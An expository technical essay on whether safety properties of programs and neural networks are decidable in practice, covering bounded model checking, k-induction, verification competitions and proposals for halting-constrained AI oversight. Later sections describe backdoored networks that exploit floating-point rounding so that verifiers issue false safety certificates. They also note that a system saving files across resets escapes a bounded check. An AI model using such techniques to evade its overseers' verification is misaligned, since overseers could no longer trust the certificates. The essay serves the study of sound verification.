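Proposals for AI oversight mention three such restrictions. The overseer may accept only programs that always halt, only systems with finitely many states, or only runs and inputs up to a maximum length. Authors often conflate these, but a guarantee of halting leaves most safety questions undecidable, whereas a limit on states or length makes them decidable, although settling them by brute force often takes far too much computation.

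### Programs that always halt

Some programming languages, such as Coq's, can express only programs that halt. In one of the simplest, every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, and no function may call itself. Such programs compute the primitive recursive functions, which include nearly everything that people compute in practice.

Any such language leaves out some programs that halt. Suppose f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on are all its programs that turn one number into another. The function that takes n to fₙ(n) + 1 is easy to compute and always gives an answer, but it differs from every program on the list, so the language can't express it.

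In return, the overseer doesn't have to check one kind of requirement separately. If an always-halting program handles each request, every request eventually gets an answer. No general procedure can confirm this for unrestricted programs.

Never-properties are still undecidable. Take any Turing machine M and write this program:

```
f(n):
  repeat n times:
    run M for one more step
    if M has halted: return 1
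  return 0
```

The program f halts on every input, after at most n passes through its loop. It returns 1 for some n if and only if M halts. A verifier that could decide whether f ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses this reduction to show that no algorithm decides whether a primitive recursive function ever returns 0, or whether it always returns 0.

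Matos points out that how undecidable a question is can still depend on the restriction. An unrestricted program can violate the property "returns 0 on every input" by looping forever on input 7, and no general procedure can confirm that it does. If the program always halts, the verifier can try the inputs one by one and will eventually find any violation.

### What becomes decidable

Rice's theorem is false for always-halting languages, since a verifier can decide a non-trivial property such as "returns 4 on input 2" by running the program. Hoyrup (2016) worked out exactly which properties are decidable in *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions*. All of them are combinations of two basic kinds:

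- The function takes particular values on finitely many inputs.
- Every finite part of the function can be compressed to some extent.

The second kind needs some explanation. Number the programs of the language 0, 1, 2 and so on. The complexity K of a list of outputs is the number of the first program that begins with those outputs. We can compute it by trying the programs in order, because each one halts. (For the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity this is impossible.) Now take the property

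$$K\big(f(0),\dots,f(n-1)\big)\le n \quad\text{for every } n.$$

This claim covers infinitely many inputs, but a verifier that receives program number 1,000 has to check it only for n below 1,000, because for larger n, program 1,000 itself begins with the right outputs and comes early enough in the list. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) shows that the same argument works if any other computable limit that grows without bound replaces n on the right.

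No number of questions could confirm this property, because the next answer might always be one that no early program gives. Reading the code therefore helps even a verifier that must always answer, whereas it doesn't help such a verifier with always-halting programs written in an unrestricted language. As in Friedberg's example, though, the only information the code adds to the answers is an upper limit, here on the program's number. Hoyrup has a simpler proof of this for always-halting languages. A verifier that knows the limit can go through all programs up to it, discard those that disagree with the answers, and wait until it has confirmed the property for the rest.

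This helps oversight only a little. Safety specifications don't concern how well a program's outputs compress, and the program f shows that "never returns 1" is not a combination of the two kinds of property. An overseer who knows only that a system always halts can check what it does on any particular inputs, but has no general method for checking all the remaining ones.

### AI systems that must halt

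In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building alignment into the design instead. They assume that someone has written a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. A system is aligned if J approves its output on every input.

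One way to restrict what the verifier examines is to start from a finite set of models proven to have the desired property and operations proven to preserve it. Anything built from them then has the property too. This avoids the undecidability in the same way a certificate does, because the record of how the system was built is the proof. The method works well for halting, since one layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and so does a stack of layers. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. A component that reads passwords and a component that sends text over the network may each be harmless alone but harmful when the first feeds the second.

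The paper points out that if a network has a fixed amount of computation and takes inputs of exactly L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output. This restores decidability but is rarely practical, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible values.

A less demanding part of the proposal applies J while the system is in use. If J rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a fixed output that J accepts. The filtered system then satisfies J on every input, without anyone having to analyse the model. Halting matters because J can't be applied to an output that never arrives. The main difficulty is writing J, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A filter that checks one output at a time would also miss harm that comes from a series of individually acceptable outputs.

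Agents bring back the original problem because, although each call to a language model halts, an agent calls the model in a loop that may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They conclude that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other non-trivial properties become decidable.

This is false in general, and f is a counterexample, since it always halts. The counter restores decidability because its limit is the same for every input. A program that always stops within N steps can read at most N symbols of its input, so only finitely many inputs can make a difference to it, and a verifier can try them all. The program f has no such limit and runs longer for larger n. If we added the counter to f, the question would change from whether M ever halts to whether M halts within N steps or so, which is decidable.

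The paper also suggests giving the system a reason to stop, with a utility function of the form

$$U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t).$$

R is the reward for reaching state s, and C is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter because it leads to halting only if the trained system maximises U, and the paper has just shown that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary system pursues the objective its designers specified.

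Melo and colleagues recognise that a decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve, and they suggest limits on the order of 2⁸⁰ cases rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At a billion cases per second, checking 2⁸⁰ cases would take one machine 38 million years and a million machines 38 years. Running a million machines for that long is just about conceivable for a very important system, but hardly for one that its developers update every month.

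### One finite system or all of them

Melo and colleagues argue that the problem remains even though any real computer has finitely many states, because verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to verify it, and so on.

The second computer needs little more than twice the memory of the machine it checks. A machine with m bits of memory and no outside input halts or starts to repeat itself within 2ᵐ steps, so we can simulate it for that long and then stop. Counting the steps takes about m more bits. The time, however, can grow exponentially with m. The verifier also doesn't need another verifier of the same kind to check it, since people can prove a checking program correct by other means, as they did for Keel.

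Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal from the opposite direction, arguing that finiteness doesn't remove the undecidability. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as the parts of a computer and their connections. First-order statements describe such structures with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object".

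The proof again starts from a Turing machine M. We write a statement that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each position on the tape. The first row contains the starting configuration, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M halts at some row. A finite grid fits this description exactly when M halts, so "this structure is not a halting run of M" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm, for each machine that never halts, that it never halts. No algorithm can do this, because never halting is not semi-decidable.

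It follows, as Gumbau Mezquita says, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. But this is undecidable for the same reason as the question about f. We can find out whether M halts within n steps for any particular n, and only the question about every n at once is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search decides whether the property holds for any fixed finite structure.

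An overseer who must approve one system on known hardware is in that position. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters to someone who wants to approve one design for every size, such as a protocol that any number of computers may join. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for all designs. A particular protocol may well have an invariant that covers every size. Gumbau Mezquita argues that AI needs the universal guarantee because a system may modify itself into a new configuration. But if the system's code is part of the m bits the verifier examines, all its later versions are states of the same finite system.

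The paper's other objection is more serious in practice. Checking even one fixed system can be PSPACE-hard, that is, at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle work out the best move in every position, but no computer could search all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. (The paper overstates the difficulty when it claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications cannot be checked in less than exponential time. The assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.) So the useful question about finite systems is how to check them without going through the states one by one.

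### Bounded model checking

In 1999 Armin Biere and three colleagues introduced bounded model checking, which leaves the search to a logic solver. The verifier picks a number of steps k and asks whether the system can reach a bad state within k steps. It writes this question as one formula:

$$\text{Init}(s_0)\land(s_0\to s_1)\land\dots\land(s_{k-1}\to s_k)\land\big(\text{Bad}(s_0)\lor\dots\lor\text{Bad}(s_k)\big).$$

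The formula is true when s₀ is a starting state, each state leads to the next, and at least one of them is bad. Each state is a row of bits, so the formula is a set of logical constraints on bits, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If it finds some, they describe a run that reaches a bad state, which a developer can replay step by step. If it proves that there are none, no run reaches a bad state within k steps.

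The system's inputs are also variables in the formula, so a single call to the solver covers every possible input. A system that reads 32 bits at each of ten steps has 2³²⁰ possible input sequences. When the solver finds that a few bit values lead to a contradiction, it rules out every sequence that contains them, so it doesn't have to try each one. In the worst case the search still takes exponential time, but on many formulas from real hardware and software it is fast.

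As a small example, take a counter with three bits that starts at 0, adds 2 at each step, and starts again from 0 when it reaches 8. The specification is that it never reaches 5. Call the bits a, b and c, worth 4, 2 and 1. Adding 2 changes them as follows:

$$a'=a\oplus b,\qquad b'=\neg b,\qquad c'=c.$$

(The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both".) The counter is at 5 when a and c are 1 and b is 0. For k = 3, the formula describes four states and has 12 variables. The solver can refute it using c alone, because c starts at 0 and never changes, while the bad state requires c to be 1. So the counter doesn't reach 5 within three steps.

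In this case, checking three steps is enough for a run of any length, because the counter goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, returns to 0 on the fourth step, and then repeats the same values.

### From k steps to every step

The formula for k = 3 doesn't by itself rule out a bad state after step 3. For that, we need to know that 3 is a completeness threshold, meaning that if the system reaches no bad state within 3 steps, it never will.

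Every finite system has a completeness threshold. A system that can reach a state can reach it without repeating any state, so with m bits of state, 2ᵐ − 1 steps are always enough. A solver can sometimes find a much smaller threshold by searching for a run of k steps that repeats no state. The three-bit counter has such a run for k = 3 but not for k = 4, so 3 steps are enough.

This method can set the threshold far too high. For example, a 64-bit memory cell that takes on any value the user enters can reach every state in one step, so the smallest threshold is 1. But a user could enter all the values one after another, so a run without repetitions can last 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps, and the solver would arrive at that threshold instead.

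Sometimes even the smallest completeness threshold is too large to check. A 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step reaches its highest value only at step 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. If that value is the bad state, no smaller k reveals the problem. Running the counter that far at a billion steps per second would take about 585 years, and the formula would have more than 10²¹ variables. Most programs have far more than 64 bits of state, since a single kilobyte is 8,192 bits. In the worst case, a threshold exists but is too large to use, so a verifier that relies on bounded model checking alone has to return "don't know" when it finds no violation.

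A method called k-induction can get around this. The verifier uses the solver to establish two things:

- In every run, the first k states are good.
- No k good states in a row lead to a bad one, whether or not the system can reach them.

The first is a bounded model check. The second holds if no states satisfy the formula

$$\neg\text{Bad}(s_1)\land(s_1\to s_2)\land\dots\land\neg\text{Bad}(s_k)\land(s_k\to s_{k+1})\land\text{Bad}(s_{k+1}).$$

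Together they imply that the system never reaches a bad state. When k = 1, this is the check for the licence program, with the specification itself as the invariant.

For the three-bit counter, k = 1 fails because 3 is a good state and leads to 5. The counter never reaches 3, but the formula doesn't include that fact. With k = 2 the solver finds the counterexample 1, 3, 5, and with k = 3 it finds 7, 1, 3, 5. With k = 4 a counterexample would need four good states in a row before 5. The only state that leads to 7 is 5, which is not a good state, so the second condition holds. The first four states, 0, 2, 4 and 6, are also good, which completes the proof.

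K-induction fails for every k on some systems. If an unreachable good state can lead either back to itself or to a bad state, a sequence can repeat the good state any number of times before reaching the bad one. We can exclude such sequences by requiring the k good states to be different, and the method then succeeds for every safe finite system once k is large enough.

The k in k-induction may have to be very large. A 64-bit version of the counter that adds 2 and must never reach 5 needs k = 2⁶³, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. With the invariant "the number is even", one step of ordinary induction proves the same property for any number of bits. Tools therefore often combine k-induction with invariants from other methods, such as interval analysis.

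A bounded check is also enough if the system's runs are bounded. If an overseer returns a system to its starting state every N steps, checking N steps covers everything it can do. But the reset has to be complete. If the system can save files and read them after the reset, its runs are longer than the overseer assumes.

### How often software verifiers give an answer

The best measurements of such tools come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 15th edition, which included 36,402 tasks with C programs. Each task consists of a program, a property, and the correct verdict, which the organisers use for scoring. Most of the properties are never-properties, such as "never reaches this error function" or "never accesses invalid memory". A tool has 15 minutes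 of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task.

For many of the properties, a verdict of "safe" counts only if the tool also supplies a certificate that an independent checker confirms. For 2026, the organisers cut the time limit for checking a certificate from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage certificates that are much easier to check than the original task was to solve.

The scoring makes abstaining more sensible than guessing. A correct "safe" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "unsafe" earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. Answering "don't know" or running out of time scores 0. With either verdict, a tool gains points on average only if it is right more than 94% of the time.

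The overall winner, UAutomizer, received 31,472 of 60,609 possible points, or 52% (SV-COMP, 2026). The table gives scores for UAutomizer and three other tools in a few categories. CBMC is a bounded model checker, and ESBMC-kind adds k-induction to the same approach.

| Category | Tasks | Maximum | UAutomizer | CPAchecker | ESBMC-kind | CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety, Juliet test programs | 3,271 | 4,709 | 3,151 | 4,709 | 4,641 | 3,851 |
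| Error function, "Hardness" programs | 6,789 | 13,578 | 664 | 8,628 | 8,718 | 346 |
| Error function, Linux device drivers | 2,318 | 4,440 | 2,731 | 2,891 | 1,608 | −4,843 |
| Error function, Intel TDX module | 836 | 1,014 | 0 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| All C tasks (weighted by category) | 36,402 | 60,609 | 31,472 | 27,979 | 23,964 | 11,066 |

Points are an imperfect measure of coverage, because proofs score more than bugs and wrong answers carry large penalties. But we can work out coverage for the 6,789 "Hardness" programs. All of them are safe, so a tool that raises no false alarms scores exactly 2 points for each program it proves safe. Assuming no false alarms, ESBMC-kind and CPAchecker each left about 36% of the programs unanswered, UAutomizer 95% and CBMC 97%. These shares include timeouts and proofs whose certificates no checker confirmed. The gap between ESBMC-kind and CBMC fits what the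 theory predicts for safe programs, where a bounded check alone often can't finish the proof. Part of the gap may have other causes, since CBMC took part without a team to maintain its entry.

CBMC's negative score on the device drivers means that it gave at least 152 wrong verdicts. A bounded checker could give such verdicts by reporting "safe" when it found no bug within its limit, but the score doesn't show whether CBMC did this. Infer, a tool designed to find bugs quickly, abstained far less than the others on the "Hardness" programs. Its score of −104,028 implies at least 6,502 false alarms on 6,789 safe programs.

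Coverage varies just as much between collections of programs. CPAchecker got full marks on the Juliet programs, which are short and written for testing such tools. The Intel TDX module is real software that isolates virtual machines on cloud servers. Of the 25 tools that tried it, 15, including UAutomizer, scored 0. CPAchecker did best with 71 points. If it made no mistakes, it settled at most 71 of the 836 tasks and left at least 91% unanswered.

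## Verifying neural networks

In one respect a neural network is a simpler program than a device driver. The most basic kind, a feedforward network, has no loops and no memory. Numbers pass through a fixed series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

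$$\text{ReLU}(s)=\max(s,0).$$

Training sets the network's parameters, which are its weights and constants. Computing the output for one input takes a fixed number of steps. A verifier has a harder task because it has to show that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel.

### Why the question is decidable

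A ReLU neuron is "on" if its sum is positive, and it then outputs that sum unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is therefore a single linear function. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, and the inputs that produce a given pattern are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities. If linear inequalities also describe the forbidden outputs, standard algorithms can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern produces a forbidden output. A verifier that checks the patterns one by one always finishes with the right answer, even though the region contains infinitely many points.

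Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed feedforward network, because its proof needs a program that can run an arbitrary program P inside it, and such a network can't do that. But checking every pattern of active and inactive neurons is too slow. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has only 300 neurons, yet that allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

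Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding out whether such a network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. The reason is that a network can encode a set of logical constraints. For the constraint "a or b or c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, include the neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(1-a-b-c),$$

which outputs 1 if the constraint fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up these neurons counts the failed constraints. The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a second output can expose any input that cheats. Asking whether both outputs can be zero at once is then the same as asking whether the constraints have a solution.

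Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, counts this kind of hardness among five proofs that AI alignment is impossible, and warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. But NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 sets of constraints encoded much as above, with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all of them. Random problems of this size are easy for modern solvers, so large networks may still be hard to verify. But the result shows that we have to measure how hard a particular network is to verify, because we can't infer it from the theorem.

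### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the specification that y is never above 3:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Interval analysis finds that both sums lie in [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. Since 4 is above 3, the verifier returns "don't know". The intervals don't record that h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

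We can recover this information by splitting the square of inputs according to the signs of the two sums. In each part the network is linear:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative | Not negative | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Not negative | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Not negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

So y is never above 2, and the verifier certifies the network.

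Splitting on every neuron would bring back the 2ⁿ patterns, so good tools first try to get more out of the bounds. Instead of two numbers, they can use straight lines. For s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) never rises above the line s/2 + 1. Putting this into the formula for y gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1=x_1+2\le 3.$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the verifier certifies the network without splitting. Carrying such lines through all the layers is called linear bound propagation.

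If the specification were "y is never above 2.5", the bound of 3 would be too weak, and the verifier would have to split the square into cases. Where x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the line for h₂ gives y ≤ 2, which proves the specification for that half of the square. Only the other half needs a second split, so the verifier checks three cases instead of four. This method, which splits only where the bounds are too weak, is called branch and bound.

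α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, combines these two techniques and runs them on graphics processors. The Greek letters stand for numbers that it adjusts to make the bounds tighter. When a later layer subtracts a neuron's output, the tool needs a line below the ReLU. Any line αs with α between 0 and 1 will do, so it searches for the best slope. The number β brings the conditions of a case into the bound. Suppose we know that some output is at most 2x₁ + x₂, which reaches 3 on the square, and are looking at a case where x₁ + x₂ is at most zero. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) can only raise the bound for inputs that belong to this case, so it remains valid for them. With β = 1 it becomes x₁, which never exceeds 1.

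Many neurons need no splitting because they are on, or off, throughout the region. As with ordinary programs, this depends on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer of these stable neurons. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in a competition benchmark built this way. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds but never splits, solved 43% of them.

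### What the tools achieve

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, about networks with between roughly 100 and 138 million parameters. For each problem, a tool has to prove a claim about a network or find an input that violates it, usually within a few minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding violations of 1,182. It gave one wrong answer, and on the other 208 problems it ran out of time, failed, or returned "unknown". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the tool solved 2,575 problems with no wrong answers on an earlier set of benchmarks.

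SuperSimple found 544 proofs in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

The share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved varied between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
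| Image recognition, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The original ACAS Xu verification work took from seconds to days per problem and left some unfinished. α,β-CROWN now solves many of the same problems in about two seconds.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool did worst on the transformers, a type of network that language models also use, even though these were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change.

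The percentages also depend on how people chose the problems. The benchmarks for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the small transformers leave out images that simple bound propagation can handle. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers, and it timed out on 5%. He then picked 60 of these problems to cover a range of difficulty, and in the competition the tool solved only 63% of them. Training had made these six networks easier to verify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the networks that had to tolerate the larger of two sizes of disturbance classified only about 57% of images correctly, while ordinary networks get over 95%.

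### How far to trust the verdicts

VNN-COMP deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, so abstaining usually makes more sense than guessing, as in SV-COMP. But VNN-COMP doesn't require tools to provide certificates for their proofs, and for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false claim of safety loses points only if another tool finds a violation.

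ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received full marks for proving all 200 claims about the small transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. This could be an advance, but a program that always answered "safe" would have received the same score, because no tool found a violation in that benchmark. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

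Other benchmarks deliberately test soundness by hiding violations that the usual search methods miss. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer came from such a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require certificates for proofs, which would remove the need to catch wrong answers this way.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Without certificates, users have to trust both the method and the AI-written program that implements it.

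### From image labels to what overseers want

Large language models now have around a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the competition's largest network. Developers can certify networks larger than VGG-16 if they design them to be easy to certify. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers of this kind with over a billion parameters.

They rely on a different check, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains. Suppose that a network's score for "cat" is 3 points above its score for any other label, and that this lead can change by at most 5 points per unit of distance between inputs. An image 0.5 away can then reduce the lead by at most 2.5, so the label stays the same. In general, a lead of m is enough if

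$$m>L\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the distance and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the greatest possible rate of change. The check takes milliseconds. But L must be small for the check to succeed, and the attention mechanism of ordinary transformers, which sets how strongly each part of the input influences the others, makes it hard to control. LipNeXt's designers therefore had to restrict which components the network may use.

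A bigger difference is the property being verified. Most of the competition's image problems concern robustness, which means that small changes to one input don't change the label. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can go up or down by one level, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. But they all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't extend to other photographs. Robustness also doesn't mean that the label is right, since a network that labels every image a cat is robust.

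The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to language. It tests small networks that recognise when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether an AI system is human, since the system should admit that it isn't. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The claim to be verified is that the small network gives the right label everywhere in a box that contains several rewordings of the sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these claims and refuted the other 662. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings outside the box. A refutation may not matter in practice, because the point that disproves the claim may not correspond to any real sentence.

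Verifiers can prove the never-properties that overseers want for some small control systems. In the benchmark cersyve, a network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier has to show that this set is an invariant, like the one for the licence program. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving the property in six. These networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and describe systems with two to six variables, whereas nobody has comparable equations for a conversation with a user.

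### Where undecidability returns

A feedforward network accepts inputs of one fixed size, but graph networks, which chemists use to study molecules, accept graphs with any number of nodes. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that no algorithm can decide, for every network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph leads to a given output. With Eric Alsmann, they later proved a similar result for idealised transformers, which read inputs of any length and calculate with unlimited precision. As in Trakhtenbrot's theorem, these problems are undecidable because an input of unlimited size can contain the complete record of a Turing machine's run, which a fixed network can check.

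Limiting the precision of the numbers made the question decidable for the transformers the three researchers studied, though it can still be extremely hard to answer. Agarwal likewise notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have finite precision and a fixed context window (the maximum length of text they can process at once) and so can't run every program.

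Connecting such a model to external memory changes this. A six-state Turing machine like Antihydra has 12 instructions, and a network with 12 hidden neurons, one per instruction, can look up which to follow. If we run this network in a loop and let it read and write an unlimited tape, it carries out Antihydra's computation. Any of the tools above could quickly verify what the network does in a single step, but nobody has proved whether the loop ever stops. An agent that saves notes to files and reads them later has the same structure. Real storage is finite, so whether a particular agent ever stops is decidable in principle, though rarely in practice.

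Verifying even a single call to a language model is far out of reach. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. That number alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the crash proofs for OSS-Fuzz libraries covered even more inputs. But people wrote those libraries in parts that each have an understandable purpose, which helps a prover find invariants. Training a language model produces only weights, and no one can yet explain most of what they do.

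### When the proof is about exact numbers

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that calculates exactly. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of the additions can also affect the result, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

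Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. To a network that recognises handwritten digits, they added neurons that compute such sums and use the results to trigger a backdoor, which makes the network give wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many images the computer processes at once. On one graphics processor, using the software library PyTorch, it labelled 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them singly.

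They then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the best hidden of the three that depended on order. The second of these didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments tested, but a sound verifier would have to show that it can't activate in any environment the certificate covers.

This is a failure of soundness, because the verifier certifies a system that lacks the property. An overseer can plan for a "don't know" answer but gets no warning that a certificate is false. The proofs may be correct, but they rely on a model of the machine that is part of the trusted base, and here that model is wrong.

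Doing the verifier's own calculations exactly doesn't prevent false certificates. Murray tested a Lipschitz-based certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. On ordinary networks, at commonly tested disturbance sizes, he found no false certificates. He then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer and had the next layer cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding obscures small differences. The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search found that 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

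These failures mostly require someone to set the weights deceptively, so they matter more to a regulator examining a supplier's network than to a developer checking its own. Murray's remedy is a certifier that calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false and still takes milliseconds per input. It restores soundness but certifies somewhat fewer inputs.

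A more direct remedy is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explores this approach, but general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

Rounding also affects evidence that a network is unsafe. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same input could violate a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a tool earns full points for finding a violation that depends on a tiny tolerance, but the violation doesn't count against a tool that claimed to have proved the specification holds, so two tools can both receive full marks for opposite answers.

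### Using an explanation of the network

If proofs about a network are hard because no one knows what its weights do, finding out should make the proofs easier. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such explanations can shorten proofs.

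In one study, researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. All of them learned roughly the same method. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. Even if the other three numbers are all one smaller than the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

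There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and measure the accuracy exactly. The other proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less computation:

| Knowledge used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (every input tried) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The network's three separate paths, and that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

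The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. It works by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers and using them to bound the rest. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the verifier in this method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The explanation works like a certificate, except that a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee instead of a rejection.

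The guarantees weaken because every explanation leaves out small irregularities in the network that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 may nearly cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a key obstacle for larger models, where errors pass through many more components.

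Average accuracy is also a different kind of property from "never does X". A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, and an overseer worried about one disastrous input would want to know that the network gets that input right.

Later researchers have obtained useful bounds for networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number and for more general operations from group theory. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more local approach. They observe a transformer's attention on one input, for instance which parts of the input receive the most, and certify that the observation still holds when the input changes slightly.

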